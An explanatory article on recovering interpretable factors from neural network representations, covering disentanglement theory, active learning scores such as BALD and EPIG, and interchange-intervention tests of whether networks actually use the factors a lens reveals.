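They then trained four kinds of VAE on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, with a different pair of factors correlated in each of three versions of the data. DMA gave the best match to the true factors in 11 of the 12 combinations. The largest improvement over the VAE's own coordinates was 29%, from 0.497 to 0.641 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the smallest of the 11 was 2%. DMA lowered the score by 22% in the remaining combination, and PCA lowered it in all 12.

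On a small classifier, the best method depended on how correlated the factors were. ICA scored 0.652 and DMA 0.369 when the factors were uncorrelated, but ICA fell to 0.311 and DMA scored 0.392 when two factors were strongly correlated. A user without labels would have to know which case applies to choose between them, and even the better method was far from perfect.

The team also applied DMA to a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds. One direction it found ran from black birds to white ones and matched people's annotations of the main colour. These photographs have no list of true factors to compare against, so this test could only show that some directions are easy to interpret.

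The assumption z = Dc matters most when comparing this work with a lens. In the parabola example, the factor was z₂ − z₁², which no matrix applied to z can produce. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their scores usually can't reach 1 because the encoder stores some factors non-linearly. A non-linear lens can undo this non-linearity, but it needs side information to replace the guarantees that linearity provided.

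### Class labels and sparsity

More recent theory replaces linearity with other assumptions. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) allows any smooth, invertible relationship between concepts and images, and uses ordinary class labels, such as "bat", instead of concept labels, such as "has wings".

This works if the classes differ in the right ways. For each concept, there must be one class that has it and a set of other classes that lack it but between them have every other concept. Take three concepts (wings, fur and stripes) and three classes:

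| | Wings | Fur | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats | yes | yes | no |
| Wasps | yes | no | yes |
| Tigers | no | yes | yes |

Tigers have fur and stripes but lack wings, which bats have, so comparing the two classes isolates wings. Similar comparisons isolate fur and stripes. The theorem also assumes that concepts are independent within each class and that the method prefers the model with the fewest links between classes and concepts.

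If all the classes are dog breeds that are furry and bark, no comparison between classes can separate fur from barking. For any pair of classes, Zheng and colleagues can still separate the concepts unique to one class from the concepts of the other. Concepts that don't depend on class, such as lighting, come out as a single block, much like a residual factor, unless further conditions hold.

In simulations, models recovered the concepts better when the data met these conditions. On real images, the team found directions that seemed to correspond to sleeve length for pullovers and heel height for boots, but they judged this by looking at edited pictures.

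Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general method for finding how much ambiguity about the concepts remains under a set of assumptions. Suppose two models fit the same representations equally well. Under certain conditions, an invertible map converts one model's concepts into the other's. This map must turn one permitted distribution of concepts into another, and one permitted way of producing representations into another. The remaining ambiguity consists of all the maps that meet both requirements.

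When the concepts are independent with equal variance and the mixture is linear, rotations and reflections can meet both requirements because they leave a Gaussian unchanged. If at most one concept is Gaussian, only changes of order and sign remain possible, which is again the ICA result. If a lens has a Gaussian prior and no limit on its shape, every invertible map that preserves the Gaussian remains possible.

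Sparsity can also replace labels. Suppose at most k concepts are active at once, and each adds its own direction to the representation. The directions are then identifiable, up to order and scale, if any 2k of them are linearly independent. In the toy network that stored five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, any two directions are independent but no three are. The guarantee therefore holds if only one feature is active at a time, because the data then lie on five lines that give the directions. If two can be active at once, the data fill the plane and the guarantee fails.

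Most sparse autoencoders don't enforce this condition. Squires and Ravikumar cite earlier findings that the same autoencoder, trained from different random starts, can learn very different features. Their theorems assume unlimited data, and their paper leaves weak supervision to future work, so the framework gives no estimate of how many labels a lens needs.

Under any of these assumptions, even perfect recovery gives only an unordered list of unnamed coordinates. Someone still has to look at examples or label a few to find out which coordinate represents thickness.

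### Factors that occur together

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that if the true factors are dependent and the model's prior is independent, a model that fits the data perfectly must mix the factors. In this case, mixed coordinates fit better than separate ones, whereas in the impossibility result they fit equally well.

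The simplest case uses the Gaussian again. If thickness and slant have a correlation of 0.6, their directions in a standard Gaussian lens are 53° apart, so they can't both be coordinates. Suppose thickness gets the first coordinate, t. The perpendicular coordinate, u, is then the part of slant that thickness doesn't predict:

s = 0.6t + 0.8u

Raising t by 1 while holding u fixed also raises slant by 0.6. Similarly, adding a beard changed a face's apparent gender. PluGeN's prior is less strict because it requires independence only once the labels are known.

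Träuble and colleagues measured the effect in a study of 4,260 models. On the 3D shapes, they made an object's size correlate with the viewing angle and scored how hard each pair of factors was to separate. When the correlation was strong, size and angle scored 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. In one model, one coordinate followed size and angle as they usually varied together, and another followed the small departures from that pattern.

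They then used labels to correct finished models, which amounts to a very small lens. They found the two coordinates that mixed the factors, fitted a linear regression from those coordinates to the true size and angle, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. The score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labels, and only slightly further, to 0.15, with 10,000. The linear correction failed when the mixture spread over more than two coordinates or when a factor had no natural order, such as colour. A non-linear correction helped in those cases.

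Labels can separate two factors only if the factors don't always vary together in the labelled examples. In a linear regression on two inputs with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times its value with uncorrelated inputs. Reaching the same precision therefore takes about 5 times as many labels at ρ = 0.9 and 50 times as many at ρ = 0.99. If every thick digit in the sample is slanted and every thin one is upright, the labels for thickness and slant are identical, and more examples with the same pattern can't separate the two factors.

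Pairs that differ in a single factor avoid much of this difficulty. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on such pairs and often got perfect disentanglement, even though the factors stayed correlated across the dataset. A small change in size at a fixed angle is direct evidence that size and angle are separate factors. But it is easier to get such pairs from a video of a robot arm than to get them for a person's sex or race, which nobody can vary while holding everything else fixed.

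### Concepts the network has merged

Correlated factors may be recoverable even when a representation mixes them. Träuble and colleagues tested a model on combinations of size and angle absent from its training data. The model reconstructed them, and the codes for these combinations extended the regular grid that the training examples formed. The representation contained the information about both factors, but its individual coordinates did not match them.

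A network can also treat two concepts as one. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that detects named concepts and then applies the rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light". Because the system is trained only on whether the car should stop, its "red light" unit can also respond to pedestrians without causing any wrong decisions in training. This error becomes dangerous if the rule changes, for example to let an emergency vehicle pass a red light when the road is clear of pedestrians, because the system must then tell the two apart.

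The same paper mentions a milder error. A system that adds two digits may represent the left digit in the units meant for the right one, and vice versa. A few labelled examples would reveal the swap, and renaming the units would correct it.

A lens can't separate factors that the representation has merged. If a pedestrian and a red light produce the same z, any lens gives them the same z*. If the two are equally common, a readout can do no better than guess which one is present, however many labels it has. Leemann and colleagues may have seen a gradual version of this. DMA and IMA improved on a VAE's own coordinates, but the advantage disappeared once the correlation between two factors passed about 0.85. They suggest that the VAE had collapsed the two factors into one.

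A readout can fail because the lens is poor or because the representation has merged the factors. Training an unrestricted classifier on z helps to distinguish these cases. If the classifier can separate pedestrians from red lights, a more flexible lens or more labels may work. If it does no better than chance with plenty of labels, the distinction is probably gone from that layer, though an earlier layer may still have it.

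### What each kind of side information fixes

The table assumes that the representation still contains the factors.

| Side information | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a Gaussian prior | The overall distribution of the lens coordinates | Any rotation, and many ways of bending |
| None, but linear and independent factors, at most one Gaussian | Every factor's direction | Names, order and scale |
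| A yes-or-no label with a linear readout | One direction, or one coordinate if the readout may use only one | The other coordinates and, in a lens that bends, what else an edit changes |
| Labels for several factors | One direction per factor | The residual, and factors that always occur together in the labelled examples |
| Pairs that share a named factor | Which group of coordinates holds the factor | The meaning of each coordinate in the group, and anything else the pairs share |
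| Pairs in which a known number of unnamed factors change | A separate coordinate for each factor, if the factors are independent and the shared sets vary enough | Names, order and scale |
| Two sketches | The difference between the two styles | Which part of that difference the user meant |
| Class labels, with sufficiently varied classes | Each concept that varies between classes | Names, and concepts that all the classes share |

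## Choosing which points to label

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples a person labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and a person might be willing to label a hundred of them. Labeling an image's thickness adds little if the lens already predicts it correctly and with confidence.

Active learning is usually pool-based, meaning that the algorithm chooses from a fixed collection of unlabelled examples. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth, 2024) describes it as a loop in which the algorithm selects an example, a person labels it, and the program updates the model on all the labels so far. The algorithm often selects the example that scores highest on a function called the acquisition function.

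### Uncertainty that a label can remove

The simplest acquisition function is the entropy of the predicted label, which is highest where the model is least certain. But a model can be uncertain because it has had too few labels, or because the example is ambiguous, like a stroke that people would call thick half the time, in which case another label won't resolve the uncertainty.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted the example whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, θ. Computing this directly means updating the model for every candidate and every possible answer, which for MNIST's ten digits would take 600,000 updates per query. They avoided this by using the symmetry of mutual information. The label gives as much information about the parameters as the parameters give about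 the label, so the score can be written as

BALD(x) = H(y | x) − E_θ[H(y | x, θ)]

BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The first term of its score is the entropy of the prediction after averaging over all the parameter settings that remain plausible. The second is the average entropy of the settings' individual predictions. The score is high when each setting gives one label high probability but the label differs between settings.

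Suppose the label is "thick" or "thin", and we draw samples of the model's unknowns:

| Point | Probability of "thick" in each sample | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 in all | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 in half, 0.95 in half | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.99 in all | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Maximum entropy can't distinguish A from B, because the average probability is 0.5 for both. BALD picks B, where a label would show which half of the samples is probably right. Houlsby and colleagues note that maximum entropy works for regression when the noise is the same everywhere, because the second term is then constant. In classification, it can keep selecting points near the boundary between classes, no matter how many points there are already labeled.

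### ILVM's acquisition function

Adel and colleagues adapted BALD to their lens by replacing the parameter settings with values of the lens coordinates z*. For point j, the score is

H(s_j) − E[H(s_j | z_j*)]

The paper describes the method as choosing the point whose side information is most uncertain overall, even though individual values of z* give confident predictions. On that description, B is again the point to label.

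The published formula doesn't quite do this. It computes the first entropy from

p(s_j) = ∫ p(s_j | z*) p(z*) dz*

where p(z*) is the prior. The prior is the same for every image, so H(s_j) is the same for every image too, and only the second term can affect the ranking. If half of all images are thick under the prior, the first entropy is 1 bit. Point C then scores 0.92, ahead of B at 0.71 and A at 0. The highest score goes to an image whose label the model can already predict.

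The paper defines its maximum-entropy baseline with the same prior, so, as printed, the baseline gives every image the same score. The second term is also a problem because it averages over q(z* | s), which depends on the label that the person hasn't yet supplied.

Both terms should use the image's own posterior, q(z* | z_j), which describes the plausible lens coordinates given the image's representation. With that change, the scores match the table. This correction applies to the printed equations. The experiments' code may well have used the corrected version, since the verbal description fits it.

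Even after the correction, the score also differs from BALD in what it averages over. The paper writes it as the mutual information between the label and ψ, the readout's weights, but the formula averages over z*, which is specific to each image, while all images share the weights. One clear label is enough to tell whether high values of a coordinate mean thick or thin for every image, but if the uncertainty is about where one smudged digit lies along that coordinate, its label mostly helps with that digit. Retraining on the label may still improve the lens elsewhere, but the score doesn't measure this.

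### Where a deterministic lens gets its uncertainty

An exactly invertible lens with fixed parameters maps each z to a single z*. The posterior is then one value, so the two entropies are equal and every image scores zero. The score can rank images only if there is uncertainty in the random starting point z₀ or in the parameters of the lens or readout.

Using z₀ gives up exact recovery of z, but modeling uncertainty about the parameters doesn't require this, because each sampled lens can still be invertible. A user could train several lenses from different random starts and treat them as the samples in the table, or keep one lens and put a probability distribution over the readout's weights.

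Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend something close to the second option. They train an encoder on unlabelled data, freeze it, and apply active learning only to a small prediction head on top. Because the encoder is deterministic, BALD depends only on uncertainty in the head. BALD is based on the assumption that the model makes an exact Bayesian update on each new label, and a small head can come closer to this than a large network. Each image also has to go through the encoder only once, so the labeller doesn't wait long between queries.

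For a linear readout, the score even has an approximate formula. Suppose the weighted sum for an image has mean μ and variance σ² under the distribution over weights, and the probability of "thick" is Φ of that sum, where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. Houlsby and colleagues derived

BALD ≈ h(Φ(μ/√(σ² + 1))) − C/√(σ² + C²) · exp(−μ²/(2(σ² + C²)))

where h(p) is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no label with probability p, and C is about 1.04. They used it for a more flexible classifier, but it needs only μ and σ. With μ = 0 and σ = 0, the image is like point A and scores zero. With μ = 0 and σ = 3, it scores about 0.67 bits. Keeping σ at 3 and raising μ to 3 lowers the score to about 0.45, because most of the plausible weights now agree on "thick".

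A Gaussian prior does not determine the lens's rotation, and no version of this score can determine it unless each readout is limited to one coordinate. If readouts can combine coordinates, the rotated lenses always predict the same label for a point, so the differences between them add nothing to the score.

### The MNIST and SVHN tests

Adel and colleagues tested their score on MNIST and SVHN. At each step they added side information for 50 more training images, retrained ILVM and computed the interpretability score on a fixed test set. They compared their method with choosing images at random and with choosing them by maximum entropy.

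They report the results only as learning curves and do not state how many labels their method saved, so the test gives little basis for estimating what a user would gain. The method calls for an expert to reveal each label, but the experiments used prepared dataset labels instead of a person.

The score ranks single images, and the paper doesn't explain how it selects each batch of 50. *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that BALD originally picked one example and retrained immediately. To save time, later users often took several of the highest-scoring examples at once, which amounts to valuing a batch by the sum of its scores. This overstates the value of similar examples. Two copies of point B have scores that add up to 1.43 bits, but if the samples reflect two possible parameter settings, labelling both copies gives only 0.88 bits about which setting is right, and no number of copies could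 give more than one bit.

*BatchBALD* scores the whole batch together, which removes the double counting. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports that this method can still fail to separate uncertainty about the model from noise in the labels. The paper proposes a score computed from the predicted probabilities instead, which performed better and was fast enough for larger batches.

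If ILVM's score measures information about each image's own z*, the scores add up correctly, because the images' coordinates are independent once the model is fixed. This works only because the score leaves out everything the images have in common, so a batch could consist of fifty near-identical digits.

### Informative about what?

BALD counts information about any parameter, including parameters that hardly affect the predictions a user needs. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that BALD ignores which inputs are common, so it can select examples of little relevance. In a set of handwritten digits, it might select an ink blot unlike any digit because different lenses disagree strongly about it.

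Their alternative, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the prediction for another input, drawn at random from the inputs that matter. A label that would only help with ink blots scores close to zero. EPIG is never larger than BALD, because a label gives information about a prediction only by giving information about the parameters.

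In the 2024 experiments with frozen encoders, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD sometimes did worse than random choice, while EPIG reliably did better. They also argue that earlier studies made random choice look better than it would in practice because they used curated pools. MNIST has roughly equal numbers of each digit and few irrelevant images, so a test on it may understate how many labels a good score could save on messier data.

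The scores also depend on how well a model separates uncertainty that more labels would remove from uncertainty that they wouldn't. In another MNIST test, the same team trained classifiers on 10 labels and then on 10,000. With 10 labels, three common approximations treated much of the uncertainty as irreducible, but the extra labels removed it. With a fourth, the estimate of irreducible uncertainty grew on many test images. These errors change which images are selected, and they are worst when labels are scarce.

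### What a person can steer

Adel and colleagues present active learning as "allowing a human to guide what 'interpretable' means", but the person guides it mainly by choosing the attributes. Choosing thickness and digit identity produces a different lens from choosing slant and width, and the acquisition function cannot reveal that slant is missing from the list.

People can also steer the readout through the labels they give. Two people may agree on what thickness is but separate thick from thin at different points. Their labels would then give the readout different cut-offs, even if the coordinate ran in the same direction. With sketches, the person also supplies the examples that define the factor.

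The acquisition function controls only which images the person sees. If the images were chosen at random, the person would have the same control over the attributes and labels, but would probably need more labels to get an equally good lens. With EPIG, a user could partly control the queries by choosing the target inputs. For example, someone who plans to edit only sevens could use sevens as the targets, and the algorithm would then select images whose labels are expected to improve predictions for sevens.

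### Choosing a concept as well as an example

When there are many attributes, labelling all of them for each selected example wastes effort on the easy ones. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) instead select each example together with a concept to label. Their reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. It estimates ten concepts for each answer, including helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity, and adds the estimates up with weights that depend on the prompt. For a given pair of answers, they might ask only which is more truthful.

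They compared four ways of choosing queries on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from 17 language models:

- random choice
- the variance of the predicted difference in the concept
- a mixture of that variance and the concept's influence on the predicted preference
- expected information gain, which is BALD applied to concept labels

Choosing points by information gain improved concept accuracy fastest across five random seeds, followed by choosing them by influence score. Choosing by variance made little difference, possibly because variance, like maximum entropy, is also high for comparisons that are simply hard to judge.

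The printed formula for information gain has its terms in the opposite order from BALD. It gives A a score of 0 and B a score of −0.71, so maximising it would select A. The reversed order is presumably a misprint, given the result and the citation of Houlsby and colleagues.

All the methods predicted preferences about equally well, so the extra concept accuracy made the model easier to inspect but did not improve its final predictions. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so the experiment shows how quickly a model can learn to reproduce those labels for truthfulness, rather than truthfulness itself. Unlike a lens, the reward model has no residual factor to hold what the ten concepts leave out.

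#### Confident mistakes

An acquisition function can't find a mistake that the model makes with full confidence. For example, the driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights can be certain about both. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training 5 to 10 concept detectors in turn. The training requires each detector to lead to correct final answers, but rewards it for disagreeing with the others about the concepts. One detector might label both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", while another labels both as "pedestrian". Their averaged prediction is then uncertain about these two concepts but still confident about green lights.

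In a test based on adding digits, the original systems got at least 90% of the sums right but identified only about 43% of the digits. For one of them, the average gap between its confidence in a digit and its accuracy was 69 percentage points. An ordinary ensemble reduced the gap to 64 points, and the ensemble trained to disagree reduced it to 37. So training the same model several times from different starting points may not produce enough disagreement to guide the labelling.

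Marconato and colleagues then used the uncertainty to choose queries in a task about coloured shapes, starting from ten labelled red squares. Concept accuracy passed 90% with 50 queries, but it levelled off at about 75% when they chose queries at random or by the original system's uncertainty.

The same approach could help a lens separate factors that usually occur together. If nearly all the thick digits in the labelled set are slanted, two lenses can attribute the labels to different factors and still predict the same labels. They would disagree about a thick, upright digit, so that is the most useful image to label. None of these experiments tested this with an invertible map. It also works only if the pool contains such a digit.

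Even well-chosen points need varied labels. Marconato and colleagues warn in their 2026 overview that ruling out every wrong assignment of concepts requires, in the worst case, labels for every combination of concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. Detectors that process each object separately can need far fewer labels, because what they learn about one object carries over to the others.

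### Asking people to rank

A yes-or-no label gives at most one bit of information, however well an algorithm chooses the example. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gets more from each query by showing a person several items at once. The person can pick the item that shows some property most strongly and label it, or rank all the items and mark where the positive ones end. With four items, there are 120 possible answers to the ranking query, so each answer can give up to 6.9 bits.

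To learn from these answers, they assume that a person's impression of an item rises linearly with a weighted sum of its coordinates in a frozen embedding, plus noise. They found this to be roughly true of several word and image embeddings. It is also the relationship that ILVM's linear readout is designed to create. With one common choice of noise, the probability that a person picks item i is

exp(k f_i) / Σ_j exp(k f_j)

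where f is the weighted sum and k is larger when people judge more consistently. Suppose four digits have thickness sums of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 1. A person picks the thickest first with probability 0.64. The model treats a ranking as a series of such picks from the items that remain, so the probability of getting the whole order right is 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.31.

The main test was to learn which words are positive and which negative from 300-number word embeddings. An algorithm similar to BALD chose the words:

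| Query | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Seconds per query | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the boundary | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Each total time is the product of the other two columns. Ranking reduces the number of queries by 85% but the time by only about 42%, and picking one word takes slightly less time overall than ranking. The team therefore also chose the type of query and the number of words by the expected information per second. They estimated that ranking ten words at a time would yield the most, and the method cut total time by more than 57% compared with actively chosen labels.

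The type of question mattered more than the choice of words. Rankings of randomly chosen words reached 75% accuracy after 315 queries, compared with 1,310 for single labels of carefully chosen words. For a lens, it may therefore be better to ask people to rank images by thickness than to look for a better acquisition function. Ranking won't help with a factor that has no order, such as animal species.

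These savings come from simulated annotators, whose answers the team drew from existing human ratings. Real people took part only in the timing study, where 83 participants provided usable data for picking words and 63 for ranking them. The simulation assumes that earlier queries don't affect later answers, though the team acknowledges that fatigue and context could change this. People may rank words less carefully after many queries.

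### When people disagree

Most active learning assumes that each example has one true label, that the annotator supplies it without error, and that every label costs the same. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that these assumptions often fail, especially for subjective judgements about text. Annotators make mistakes, but they can also disagree for good reasons.

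Suppose one person calls a stroke thick when its thickness coordinate is above 0, and another only when it is above 1, so they disagree on every image between 0 and 1. If the program mixes their labels without recording who gave them, each of these images looks like point A. Maximum entropy would keep selecting them. BALD would stop selecting them once the model had learnt that the labels split evenly, but a single readout would still match neither person's view.

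If the program records who gave each label, it can fit a separate cut-off for each person on the same lens coordinate. It can then predict where people will disagree. Gruber and colleagues describe a method that trains a model to predict how much annotators will disagree about an example, then selects the examples where this prediction differs most from the main model's uncertainty. If the main model is confident about an image on which people probably disagree, the image is worth showing to several annotators.

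They also propose that the algorithm should choose who labels each example, for instance to make sure a minority view appears in the data. Their conceptual paper includes no experiments, so it leaves open how many extra labels this would take. In a lens, the choice of annotators helps define each factor. A coordinate called "attractive" or "trustworthy" would depend heavily on whom the researchers asked, though "thick" may vary little from person to person.

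## Testing whether the network uses the factors a lens shows

A network can store a factor without using it. Suppose a digit classifier's representation has two coordinates, one that determines the digit and one that encodes the ink colour, and the last layer gives the second coordinate a weight of zero. A lens can show the colour perfectly, and a linear readout can predict it without error. But if a user changes the colour in the lens, maps the result back to the representation and runs the last layer, the classifier gives the same answer.

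### The lens as a probe

A probe is a separate model that researchers train to predict some property from a frozen network's representation. A lens with a linear readout is a probe too. The readout computes

w · T(z) + b

which is linear in z* = T(z) but as non-linear in z as T is. In the parabola example, the lens does the bending, and the lens isn't part of the network.

A high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computes. A flexible probe can learn to estimate stroke thickness from raw pixels, so it can do the same from z if z still contains most of the information in the pixels.

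In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising them. For a lens on the 3D chairs, a user could give each chair a random yes-or-no label, train the readout on some views of each chair and test it on others. If the readout predicts these labels as well as it predicts width, the lens may be recognising individual chairs and looking up their widths.

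A year later, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. The probe trains on the labels sent so far and predicts the next batch, and labels that it predicts confidently and correctly take almost no bits to send. Without a probe, a thousand balanced yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits to send. A probe that learns the pattern from fifty examples might reduce this to 200 bits. One that needs 900 examples would save very little, even if both end up equally accurate.

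Researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's complexity against its accuracy, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. And even a very simple probe would find the colour in the digit classifier above. To learn whether a network uses a factor, we have to change the factor and see whether the network's output changes.

### Swapping a factor between two inputs

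Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this test precise by comparing the network with an algorithm it might be carrying out. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. A common way to make such a change is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have for a different input.

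Their example is a small network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It answers "yes" if the two pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesised algorithm first checks each pair for a match and then compares the results. In the network, two hidden units process the first pair:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both are 0 if the inputs match, and exactly one is 1 if they differ. Take the base input (1, 0, 1, 1), for which the answer is "no", and replace its hidden units with those from four source inputs:

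| Source's first pair | Algorithm's answer | Network, both units swapped | Network, only h₁ swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 1 | no | no | yes |
| 1, 0 | no | no | no |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. It is 100% when both units are swapped and 75% when only h₁ is swapped, so the two units jointly encode the variable "the first pair matches".

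In larger networks, a variable rarely has its own units. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Geiger developed with other colleagues, therefore looks for new coordinates in which it does:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input to get z_b and z_s.
2. Map both to new coordinates, T(z_b) and T(z_s), with an invertible map.
3. Replace one block of coordinates in T(z_b) with the same block from T(z_s).
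4. Map the result back with T⁻¹ and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's.

The network stays frozen while training adjusts T to make the answers agree as often as possible. The original method used orthogonal matrices, but any invertible map works, including those that lenses use. The main difference is that DAS is trained on the network's answers after swaps, while the lenses in earlier sections are trained on labels or pairs, which don't show how the network responds to an edit.

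A user can still score a finished lens this way. For a classifier of coloured digits, take a red seven as the base and a green three as the source. Swapping the digit group should change the answer to three, and swapping the colour group should leave it at seven. This test is stricter than the one Esser and colleagues ran on their classifier. They recorded whether the predicted class changed but didn't specify what it should change to.

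The swap should cover a whole group. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that swaps of whole blocks keep their meaning under any invertible change of coordinates within each block. The blocks can also be reordered, as long as the user keeps track of where each one went. No wider class of changes guarantees this for every algorithm. An edit to a single coordinate can stop being one under a change within a block. Suppose two yes-or-no coordinates x₁ and x₂ become y₁, which is 1 if they differ, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so the edit involves both coordinates. Image pairs don't fix the individual coordinates in a lens's digit group, so only a swap of the whole group has a fixed meaning.

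### Why an unrestricted map always passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that an unrestricted invertible map can reach 100% IIA for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network. Their theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as with digital images or text,
- different inputs have different representations at every layer,
- at every layer, each possible answer has some representation that produces it,
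- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer, and
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption is weaker than it sounds, because a classifier that has almost discarded colour still satisfies it if its representations of red and green sevens differ in the tenth decimal place. The team also proved that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, satisfy it with probability 1 when their weights are random.

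The proof uses a map that works as a lookup table. Each possible input gets a number, and the map gives input 5 the coordinates (5, 5) and input 9 the coordinates (9, 9). The first coordinate is the block to swap, so swapping it from input 9 into input 5 gives (9, 5), which no real input has. These two numbers identify both inputs, so they determine the algorithm's answer after the swap. The inverse map can send (9, 5) to any unused representation that makes the network give that answer. Each answer has infinitely many such representations, so the map never has to reuse one and stays invertible.

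In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only outputs the result. Invertibility doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict how the map handles points that real inputs never reach. However, the map in the proof doesn't have to be continuous, so the theorem doesn't show that a normalizing flow of practical size could learn it.

### What trained maps can fit

The team compared orthogonal maps with reversible residual networks to find out what is learnable. They first used a small three-layer network trained on a version of the matching task whose inputs are lists of four numbers. With orthogonal maps, IIA for the match variables dropped substantially at the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept them. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer pointed to a particular location.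 The most complex maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

One hypothesised algorithm copies the first input and uses it later. IIA for this algorithm stayed near 50% with every type of trained map. The reversible network could fit more than 99% of the training swaps when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. The team concluded that the network was probably too small to learn the complicated map that the theorem describes.

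They then trained networks to use a known algorithm. If P, Q and R are each true when a particular pair of inputs matches, "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" gives the same answers as "Q and (P or R)", but the intermediate steps differ. For a network trained on the first version, orthogonal maps gave nearly perfect IIA for that version from the second layer on, and only about 75% for the other. For a network trained on the second version, the first scored about 65%. With the non-linear maps, both versions scored almost perfectly in both networks. This is the most worrying result for a flexible lens, because the test could no longer identify which algorithm a network had been trained to use, even though that was known.

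The same thing happened in language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben met at the shop. Ben gave the book to", where the answer is Ana. The algorithm's variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The experiment used four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the largest two learn the task, but non-linear maps reached perfect IIA on randomly initialised versions of all four.

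The largest model became able to do the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps of one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and orthogonal maps came close only in the fully trained model. The scores of the simplest maps therefore followed the model's ability most closely.

#### The dilemma

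Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe the theorem's map as a form of extreme overfitting and argue that a useful map should also work on new data. In one test, they trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another. On the random model, even the non-linear map failed. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly, and the orthogonal map scored reasonably well. They discuss the failure as if it were general, but their detailed results show it only for the random model.

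They found no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. They suggest using a linear map when there is good reason to think that the network stores the factor linearly. Otherwise, the user has to weigh complexity against accuracy case by case. Even orthogonal maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy on the task, so these maps too may have learned part of the task.

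A linear map can't straighten the parabola, which is why a lens may use a non-linear one. But each layer added to the lens makes a good score weaker evidence about the network.

### Parasite features

Restricting the lens to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also pass the swap test for factors the network doesn't use.

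Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a neuron whose value, g, records whether the subject is male or female, and whose output is connected to nothing. Another value, n, controls the verb, making it singular when n is below 0 and plural when n is above 0. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, and n = −1 for both.

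A lens can have the coordinates c₁ = g and c₂ = n − g. This map is linear with determinant 1, and its inverse is g = c₁ and n = c₁ + c₂.

| | c₁ | c₂ | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | is |
| The man, with c₁ from "the woman" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | are |
| The woman, with c₁ from "the man" | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | is |

The gender neuron g has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the verb. Swapping the coordinate c₁, which predicts gender perfectly, still changes the verb, because changing g while holding n − g fixed also changes n. The verb changes exactly as it would if the model's grammar required plural verbs for women.

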